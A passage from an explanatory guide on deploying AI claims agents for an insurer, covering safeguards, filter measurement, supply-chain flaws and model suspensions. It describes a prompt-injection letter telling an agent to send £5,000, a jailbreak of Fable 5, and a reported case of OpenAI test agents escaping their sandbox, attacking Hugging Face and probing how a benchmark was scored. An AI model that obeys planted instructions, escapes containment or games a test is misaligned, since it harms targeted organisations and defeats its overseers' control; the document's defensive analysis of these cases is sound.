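A useful report includes the exact input, the model version, the settings, and the number of failures and attempts, with all personal data removed. The insurer should deal with mistakes caused by its own claims manual. It should tell the developer about hijacks, unequal treatment and invented facts that persist when it changes the prompt. It should tell the host about cut-off text, another customer's data in an answer, and any failure that occurs on the endpoint but not on a local copy.

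Anyone who finds a working attack should first report it privately to the developer and host, because it may work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues shared the attacks on each company's models with that company, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes. With open weights, the developer can't fix other companies' copies, so hosts should also pass warnings on to their customers.

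The insurer needs information in return. A host should report any exposure of the insurer's data, and any attacks on other customers that could affect the insurer. A developer should publish its hijacking results for each malicious task, with the number of attempts, and announce serious failures it discovers after release. Developers vary in how much they publish. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, covers hijacking tests by the company and by Gray Swan. Z.ai, as CAISI noted, published no agent-security results of its own for GLM-5.2, so customers had to rely on outsiders to learn how easily someone could hijack it.

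## Supplying safeguards and measuring what they stop

The tests show the insurer which failures its agent is prone to. A better claims manual may fix some of them. The rest need safeguards, and where the model runs determines how many of these the insurer has to supply itself.

### What travels with the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can build in two safeguards before release: removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Filters, account checks and misuse monitoring depend on the company that runs the service. A developer can publish its filters with the model, but whoever runs the model can easily switch them off, as Casper and colleagues point out.

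The table shows what the insurer inherits, what it must add and what it must ask the host about.

| Safeguard | A: closed model, developer's API | B: open weights, own servers | C: open weights, third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Inherits, if the developer filtered | Inherits, if the developer filtered | Inherits, if the developer filtered |
| Trained refusals | Inherits | Inherits, but its own changes can weaken them | Asks whether the host has changed the model |
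| Filters for weapons, hacking and other general misuse | Inherits | Adds | Asks which are on and what they block |
| Filters for hidden instructions and leaked bank details | Adds | Adds | Adds |
| Account checks, misuse monitoring and bans | Inherits for its own account; adds for policyholders | Adds for policyholders | Asks what the host monitors; adds for policyholders |
| Rate limits | Inherits one for its account; adds one per policyholder | Adds | Asks about the host's; adds one per policyholder |
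| Tool and payment limits, human approval, logs of the agent's actions | Adds | Adds | Adds |

Even in option A, the insurer has a lot to add, because the developer usually sees only the insurer's account and not the policyholders behind it. If one fraudster's letters triggered enough alerts, the developer could suspend that account, which would stop every claim from being processed.

In option C, the missing filter may change the results of safety tests. Anzen Research tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with its filter on, and on a third-party host that ran the official weights without a filter. The results differed materially, but reasoning mode was on in the first set-up and off in the second, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the filter.

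### How the added safeguards work

Suppose a claim letter contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to send £5,000 to a new account. An input filter, often a small model trained to recognise such text, scores the letter before the claims model reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends the letter to a handler instead. An output filter checks the agent's messages and tool calls in the same way. It can also use simple rules, such as blocking any message containing an account number that isn't part of the current claim.

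If both filters miss the instruction, limits on the agent's tools can still contain the damage. The insurer should build these limits into the claims system, because a hijacked agent may ignore any that are written only in its prompt. For example, the agent's login could give access only to the current claim, and the system could reject any draft above the payment cap. The insurer can rely on these limits more than on any filter because they work however the model behaves.

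Human approval works only if handlers keep reading the drafts. Someone who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row may stop checking. The insurer can measure this by adding 20 deliberately wrong drafts to the queue each month, with payment on them blocked, and counting how many the handlers reject. If they reject 12, they probably catch between 36% and 81% of such errors. The insurer would then need to revise the cost comparison between the three options, which assumed that handlers notice every mistake.

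Rate limits restrict how often someone can try an attack. In the earlier example, a fraudster who sent 100 letters had a 39% chance of hijacking the agent at least once, but a limit of five letters would reduce that to 2.5%. A fraudster can get round a limit per claim by opening more claims, so the insurer should also set a limit per policyholder and cap the total that the agent can draft in a day.

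Logs let the insurer find out which claims an attack affected, although they don't stop the attack. Each entry should record the letter, the filter scores, the tool calls, the model version and the handler who approved the draft. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the logs.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found such material in two of the later stages of training, mid-training (which continues general training on selected text) and reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). Moonshot kept the general programming material.

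The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The released model therefore fails twice as often. Its predecessor scored 33%, according to The Next Web, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

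Filtering may be hard to improve much without damaging useful skills. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit attacking skills that are closely tied to defensive ones. They suggest that the effects of filtering last longer when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. Even in science, filtering doesn't always work, and they cite an ineffective attempt on gpt-oss.

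Filtering training data protects a model for longer than training it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained on data without material related to biological threats. They mostly withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps can undo safeguards added after the main training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step run on a model with 6.9 billion weights takes about ten hours on an H200 GPU and costs only $50. The attacker would also need a suitable dataset and the skill to do the fine-tuning.

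Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then measured the cost of undoing data filtering in models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins, but further training on the missing data restored almost all of it. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79.

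The cost rose with model size, so it would probably be much higher for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. But the results may not apply to that model, because both studies filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot filtered the data for later stages. Filtering seems likely to hinder an attacker who lacks money, skill or data, but not a well-funded group.

Filtering pretraining data also helps ordinary deployers, because harmless fine-tuning is less likely to undo it than to undo trained refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back the missing knowledge.

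### When the insurer's own changes weaken refusals

A deployer can damage a model's refusals without meaning to. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, warn that a model fine-tuned on harmless medical, legal or coding material may comply with requests it used to refuse. They have an interest in the problem because they make a tool for repairing such damage, but Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), at Canada's National Research Council, give the same warning in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They add that most well-meaning developers probably don't know their model has become less safe.

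Adapting a general model for medicine doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. Safety got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but consistently improved in UltraMedical.

*AlignMerge* (2025) reports that simple merges of two models sometimes gave technical hints in response to harmful requests and sometimes refused harmless ones, such as questions about basic medical triage.

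The effect of quantization is hard to predict. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts and its copy with 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often after quantization on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The original went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time and the copy 24.2%. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither model significantly.

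Kaya also changed the weights at random, by as much as the rounding errors had. On average these changes had almost no effect, so the pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. The insurer has to compare each copy with its original, because it can't assume that one 4-bit copy is safe just because another was.

For this retest, the engineers turn the filters off and give both versions the same harmful requests and the same legitimate requests that sound alarming. They should compare overall rates, because individual answers change easily. In Kaya's study, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the main test even for 8-bit copies, but the overall rate did not change significantly. Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could also alter safety results, so the insurer should retest each time it retrains the model.

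Suppose the original model refuses 270 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refuses 246 (illustrative figures). The fine-tuned version has stopped refusing 34 requests and started refusing 10 others. The paired method used earlier to compare two models gives a drop of 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 12, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers could try to repair the model, but if they only wanted it to write in the company's style, it would be easier to go back to the original and put examples in the prompt.

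### Measuring a filter

The engineers need to test a filter, as well as the model, on both legitimate and harmful letters. The legitimate set should include difficult cases, such as a letter that quotes a burglar's threats in full and one in which a customer writes "please ignore my previous letter".

Even a filter that does well on both sets can raise mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a host receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

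| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or 8.7%. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *cb*/(*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

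When *b* is this small, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful requests. Even if a filter caught all 100, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise the figure to 49%.

If the host blocks every flagged request, it turns away 999 legitimate requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones. If its staff spend two minutes reviewing each flagged request, they need 36 hours of working time a day. The host could instead pass flagged requests to a slower, more accurate filter. If that filter keeps 95% of the harmful requests and clears 90% of the legitimate ones, about 190 remain flagged, of which 90 are harmful. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if they are similar models.

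The insurer could manage with the first filter alone. With 50,000 letters a year and the same share of harmful ones, it would get about ten alarms a week. A handler could read those in 20 minutes, and a false alarm would only delay a claim.

The archive has plenty of legitimate letters for measuring false alarms, but examples of attacks are scarce. If the filter catches 95 out of 100 attacks, its true catch rate could be between about 89% and 98%, and a new kind of attack could bring it far lower.

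### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, filters blocked Hugging Face while it was investigating an attack on itself. AI agents had broken into the company between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents were running on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that customers normally face. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that let them install packages.

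Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of what followed. The agents took over an outside sandbox and used it to attack the system that processes datasets on Hugging Face. One method exposed secret keys and source code, and another let them run their own commands. They then moved further into the company's network. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark or a related one. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but METR concluded in its August investigation that they mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored.

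Hugging Face detected the attack with help from its own AI monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then wanted to use AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

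The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted. Because the model ran locally, the log and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

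Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, describes a similar problem in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Ng's team asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check the team's own open-source program for security flaws. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model, so the team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Both cases show that hosted safeguards can block legitimate work, but not how often they do. Hugging Face and Ng also have a stake in open models. The attack provides little evidence about whether filters stop attackers, because OpenAI had switched its filters off. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

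For the insurer, option A carries the same risk. If malicious instructions in a letter hijack the claims agent, the engineers will have to examine letters like it, and the developer's filter may block those letters. In option B, no outside filter can interfere, and customers' bank details stay in-house. But GLM-5.2 needs far more hardware than the single GPU in the insurer's budget, and a smaller model may not be good enough. In option C, a host without filters might accept the log, but the insurer would be sending the host any passwords and bank details in it.

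The insurer can use one model for claims and another for emergencies. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model checked and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that investigation tools will work on real attack material. The engineers could test this in an afternoon by giving their model some old phishing emails and a log from a simulated hijack.

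### Trusted-access programmes

A host can also reduce wrongful refusals by checking who is asking. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it announced that it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can help analyse a compiled program without its source code. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage rules, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing among the behaviour it aims to prevent.

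Identity checks help because the base rate of harmful requests is lower among verified defenders. If only one in 100,000 of their requests is harmful, about one in a thousand of the example filter's alarms would be correct, and relaxing the filter for them would let through very little extra harm. But a dishonest defender, or someone who steals a verified account, would also get a more permissive model, so the host has good reason to watch these accounts closely.

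OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the attack. The programme was already five months old, but it would have helped only if Hugging Face had joined in advance and used OpenAI's models for the investigation. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that OpenAI was also offering its cyber models through security companies. Getting access that way would probably suit the insurer better than applying directly. The insurer can ask the security firm it would call after an attack whether the firm has this kind of access or a tested model of its own, and where the firm would send the logs.

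## Checking software, data handling and continuity of supply

Filters and payment caps work only if the software around them works, and the insurer can't use a model its supplier has switched off, even if it passed every test. Official guidance covers both problems. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced advice from American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies on keeping AI systems developed by someone else confidential, intact and available. In May 2026, agencies from the same five countries published a 30-page guide to AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as their first cybersecurity guidance on the subject. The NSA, one of the American agencies, calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential.

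### Flaws in the serving software

Only option B requires the insurer's engineers to maintain GPU drivers and a serving program, but every option needs some software on the insurer's side, such as a library for calling the API and the tools that let the agent look up policies. Many companies also use a gateway, a program that passes requests to one or more models, stores the access keys and tracks spending.

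The serving program vLLM had at least three serious flaws in the first half of 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes one that let an outsider take over a server running a video model. The attacker sends a broken image, and vLLM replies with an error message containing a memory address. Computers place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't target them, but this leak cuts the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*. The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video. Decoding the video overflows the memory set aside for it, which lets the attacker run commands on the server.

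A default installation of vLLM required no password, and the attack could work even on servers that required an API key. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. An insurer that let customers send videos of damage to a video model would have needed that version urgently, but an insurer using a text-only model would not have been at risk.

The other two flaws let a malicious model repository run code on the server. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that vLLM could load a repository's custom Python code without checking whether the user had allowed it, so the code could run even if engineers had left custom code switched off. The third flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), affected servers that ran Python in its optimised mode, and vLLM did not fix it until version 0.22.0. An insurer that installed vLLM in January and never updated it would have had all three flaws.

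### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway, so customers of both closed and open-weight models use it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), they had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases.

The malware ran as soon as a program loaded any part of the package. It searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM doesn't own. It also installed itself as "System Telemetry Service" and contacted another address for further instructions.

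PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Anyone who installed the package in that time without specifying a version could have received the malware. Some of them may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other agent tools install it automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe, because the image specified the exact version of each package it needed.

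LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, with isolated environments and signatures on its container images. But according to LiteLLM (2026), its own process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. This version stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the computer remotely. Checking the signature would have done little to protect customers, because the attackers had got into the process that signed the releases.

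Ordinary controls would have done more. The insurer can pin its software by specifying the exact version of every package, including those installed by other packages. It can also wait a week before accepting a release that fixes nothing urgent. That wait would have avoided all three malicious versions, because LiteLLM or PyPI withdrew them within a day.

The insurer can also isolate the gateway by letting it connect only to the model's address and the claims system. The March malware could then not have sent anything to models.litellm.cloud, which a busy engineer might have mistaken for a genuine address in a log. Least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, limits what a thief can take. OSV advised victims to assume that they had lost every credential the software could reach. If the gateway's machine holds only one API key, with a monthly spending limit, the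 insurer has only one key to replace.

Pinning also preserves old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but LiteLLM later announced that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks API keys, which let an attacker send commands to the database. That range includes 1.82.6, so a company that pinned it and never updated would still have the flaw.

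The insurer therefore needs to set patching deadlines as well as pin versions. It could allow 48 hours for a flaw that an outsider can exploit without logging in, two weeks for other security fixes, and until the next quarterly update for everything else (illustrative figures). The first deadline may need to be shorter. LiteLLM warns that attackers' AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users upgrade, and it plans to distribute the most urgent fixes privately first.

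Option A carries all of these risks too. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's Python API client and more than 170 other packages. LiteLLM was not affected because it calls Mistral's API directly and does not install that client.

### Where a claim letter goes

When a customer's letter arrives, the insurer's claims system stores it, and the agent's software copies it into a prompt. The agent resends its history with each request, so it sends the letter ten times for a claim that takes ten steps. Each time, the gateway may log a copy before the request reaches the model.

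In option A, the letter then goes to the developer, which may keep requests for a time to look for misuse. In option C, it goes to the host, which may rent its machines from another company. Using a router such as OpenRouter would add one more company. In option B, the letter can stay with the insurer, although copies may build up in server logs, crash reports and backups. If the engineers use an outside service to monitor errors, that service may receive parts of the letter.

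This table gives the likely answers to the questions the insurer should ask. For A and C, the actual answers depend on the contract and the supplier's current policies.

| Question | A: closed model, developer's API | B: open weights, own servers | C: open weights, third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do copies end up? | Developer's servers or a cloud company's | Insurer's servers and backups | Host's servers, or those of the company it rents from |
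| For how long? | Developer's policy, unless the contract changes it | Insurer decides | Host's policy, unless the contract changes it |
| Who can read them? | Authorised staff, for example after a filter raises an alarm | Insurer's administrators | Host's staff, and perhaps its suppliers' |
| Can anyone train on them? | Developer, if the terms allow it | Only the insurer | Host, if the terms allow it |
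| Which subcontractors are involved? | Cloud, support and monitoring companies | None, unless the insurer rents servers or sends logs out | Data-centre, support and monitoring companies |
| Whose legal orders apply? | Those of countries with power over the developer or its suppliers | Those of countries with power over the insurer | Those of countries with power over the host or its suppliers |

The last row depends on which courts and governments have power over the company, as well as where its servers are. A court can order a company to keep records that its policy says it will delete, and an American company may have to hand over data that it stores in London. The choice of host can also change which governments could obtain the letter, even if the open-weight model is the same. The insurer sends the letter to a Chinese company if it uses GLM through Z.ai's API, and to an American company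 if it uses GLM through Fireworks.

B gives the insurer the most control over the letter, but also makes the insurer responsible for deleting it and controlling who can access it. Gateway logs need particular care. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that some of its logs could contain API keys in plain text if a customer's own filter returned the entire request. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have copied the keys.

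### Audit reports and zero retention

Suppliers often answer security questions by sending an audit report, such as a SOC 2 report, for which an accountancy firm has examined the supplier's security controls. An audit report is much better evidence than a page on the supplier's website. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitable on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

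The insurer should check that the audit's scope includes the API it will use. It should also read the exceptions the auditor found, the list of subcontractors excluded from the audit, and the controls the auditor expects customers to operate themselves. An audit that ended in June can't show that the controls still worked in October, and a clean report doesn't guarantee that the systems are secure.

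Under a zero-retention agreement, the supplier promises not to store prompts and answers once it has replied. This reduces what a thief or a court can later obtain from the supplier. The supplier still has to process the letter, and the promise may not cover uploaded files, requests flagged by a misuse filter or records the supplier must keep by law. It also doesn't cover copies in the insurer's own gateway. The insurer can't check for itself whether the supplier has deleted anything, so it relies on the contract and whatever the auditor tested.

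Zero retention may also be unavailable for the model the insurer wants. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study and stop jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company acknowledged that this requirement hurt it with customers. An insurer whose rules forbid suppliers from keeping letters would have had to choose another model.

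Keeping letters for less time can greatly reduce the harm. At 50,000 letters a year, a supplier that keeps each letter for 30 days holds about 4,100 at any time, while one that keeps them for a year holds 50,000 (illustrative figures). The insurer can reduce the harm further by removing bank details before sending each letter, since the agent rarely needs them to decide whether the policy covers a leak.

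### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In an incident reported in October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, entered some of Anthropic's internal systems under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers first tried for several days without success. Its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal Slack messages.

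Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral hadn't reached source code or model weights. Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, reported that Cathedral also couldn't access customers' messages or the models' answers. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it kept the affected services off until their suppliers confirmed the fixes.

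The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security and failed to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it benefits from a dramatic finding, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and had reason to play the finding down. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said the whole industry has this problem.

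The insurer should ask its supplier which outside software can reach any system that holds the insurer's data, including contact details. If the insurer had asked Anthropic only about protection of its model servers, an accurate answer could still have left out the route used to get in. The insurer should also ask whether the supplier keeps prompts separate from its sales and personnel systems. Anthropic says that separation held.

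The insurer should also ask how quickly the supplier would notice an intruder and tell its customers. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That is a fairly good answer, though it is unclear what the monitoring missed. The insurer should ask the same questions of a small host in option C, which may have less monitoring and fewer staff to read the alerts.

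Stolen contact details can also lead to an attack on the insurer itself. Someone who knows which engineer manages the account could send a convincing email asking for a new API key. The engineers should agree never to send a key by email, whoever asks.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

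At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The directive, which took effect immediately, told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

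Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when access ended by running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m., and at 9:59 p.m. the API returned a "not found" error recommending Opus 4.8. This was less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Buying the model through a cloud company didn't protect customers from losing access. In a notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon announced at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic's other models stayed available on both services.

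Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could get past Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

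If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed a capability that was still available elsewhere, which makes it harder for customers to predict which model an order might affect next. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, and advises companies to prepare for others.

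On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic returned Fable 5 to its own services the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The service returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocked a request, the system told the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Customers couldn't assume that good test results from 10 June still applied on 1 July.

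A British insurer that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model at 2:59 a.m. on Saturday. At an illustrative rate of 100 claims a day, about 225 claims would have been waiting by 9 a.m. on Monday, and about 1,850 by the time the model returned. The insurer would have lost access even if there had been a way to check nationality, because the order covered foreign nationals abroad.

### Retirements and price rises

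A developer usually announces in advance when it will retire an old version, and customers move to a newer one. The insurer then has to adapt its prompts, rerun the 400 claims, and repeat the tests for hijacking and unequal treatment. If that takes six weeks and the developer gives 60 days' notice (illustrative figures), the engineers have less than three weeks to spare. They would have none if the notice came just before a cold spell that burst hundreds of pipes. So the insurer should ask about the minimum notice period before signing, and maintain its tests so that someone can rerun them in a day.

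Prices can change at short notice too. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. After complaints, it extended full access to 12 July.

In the earlier cost comparison, running the model in option A costs the insurer 30p per claim, so doubling the price would add £900 a month. In option C, it costs only 4p, and the price would have to rise by 150% before C cost more overall than A does now. The thin margins of Chinese developers are therefore a smaller risk to this insurer than to a company that uses millions of tokens per task.

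### How an open-weight model can fail its user

Nobody else can switch off a model on the insurer's own servers, but it may still become unusable. A developer that abandons a model stops correcting its template and releasing improved weights. Serving programs may later stop supporting its design. The engineers would then have to choose between an old version of vLLM with known security flaws and a new one that runs the model badly or not at all. They should test each upgrade with the conformance check before installing it, and start looking for a replacement model when support becomes doubtful.

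Option B also relies on a single GPU and two engineers. If the GPU fails, a replacement may take weeks to arrive, so the insurer should know where it can rent the same type and how long the set-up takes. If one engineer leaves while the other is on holiday, the insurer may have nobody who knows how to restart the server. Written instructions help only if someone other than the engineers has followed them successfully, so an IT contractor could try them once a year.

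The insurer shouldn't rely on one download site either, because a site can remove a model, be attacked or change its terms. The private copy that protects the insurer from altered files also solves this problem, if the insurer keeps a second copy in another building. Both copies should include the serving software and the quantization tool, because the insurer can't restart the agent with the weights alone.

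### Restrictions on Chinese models

US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. Neither the open letter's signatories nor Anthropic asked for a ban, but the government could still impose one. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, so the insurer should consider how a ban would affect it.

The effect would depend on what the ban covered. If it applied only to American companies' use, a British insurer could legally keep running GLM on its own servers. In option C, an American host might have to drop the model, perhaps with as little warning as Anthropic had in June. An American parent company or business partner might also ask the insurer to stop using it. If Britain introduced its own ban, the files would still work in option B, but the insurer could no longer use them legally.

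A ban might also cover models that other companies have built from Chinese ones. The insurer's bill of materials would show whether a model with an American name was built from Qwen. An insurer that chooses a Chinese model can limit the risk by testing a non-Chinese fallback, such as Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### The insurer's fallback plan

A good fallback has as little as possible in common with the main model. The table lists a suggested first-choice fallback for each option, along with what could still stop both the main model and the fallback.

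| Main option | First fallback | What could stop both |
|---|---|---|
| A: closed model, developer's API | Open-weight model at a third-party host | A fault in a shared gateway or cloud service |
| B: open weights, own servers | The same weights at a third-party host | A ban on the model, or a serious flaw in its weights |
| C: open weights, third-party host | The same weights at a second host | A ban on the model, or a serious flaw in its weights |

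For B and C, the insurer also needs a second model from a different developer, even if it is somewhat less accurate. For A, another model from the same developer would have been enough in June, because Opus 4.8 stayed available. A backup from the same developer wouldn't help if that developer suspended the insurer's account or had a general outage.

A gateway makes it easy to move between models, but if it fails, the insurer can lose access to both the main model and the fallback. The insurer can keep a connection to the fallback that bypasses the gateway. It should also search its software for every place that calls the main model. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking aliases, routing rules and automatic fallbacks, as well as suppliers that may call the model on the customer's behalf. The firm also warns that a replacement model may need its own review of data handling and validation, so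 the insurer should complete that review and sign the contract in advance.

Suppose the insurer chooses A and keeps the open-weight model from option C as its fallback. The fallback got 84% of the test claims right, compared with 88% for the closed model. It is good enough for a few weeks if handlers know to check its drafts more carefully. Rerunning the test on all 400 claims costs £16, at 4p per claim, so the insurer can afford to do it every month.

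Most household claims can wait a few hours, so the insurer sets a target of four working hours for the switch. Handlers take urgent claims themselves in the meantime, including at weekends. The software should alert an engineer after three "not found" errors in a row, because retrying won't restore a model the developer has disabled.

Twice a year, the engineers hold a drill on an ordinary working day:

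1. One of them blocks the main model's address without telling the other, and starts a clock.
2. The other follows the written instructions to switch to the fallback, using the prompts already written for it.
3. The agent processes 50 old claims with known answers. If it gets fewer than 36 right, the engineers look for a fault, because a model that is normally right 84% of the time would do that badly only about once in 100 drills.
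4. They check that the filters, payment cap and logs still work, and that handlers can see which model wrote each draft.
5. They stop the clock, switch back and correct the instructions.

The first drill takes seven hours (an illustrative figure). The API key for the host has expired, the account's spending limit is too low for a full day's claims, and the claims system rejects the fallback's tool calls because they use a different format. After the engineers fix these faults, the next drill takes two hours and 40 minutes.

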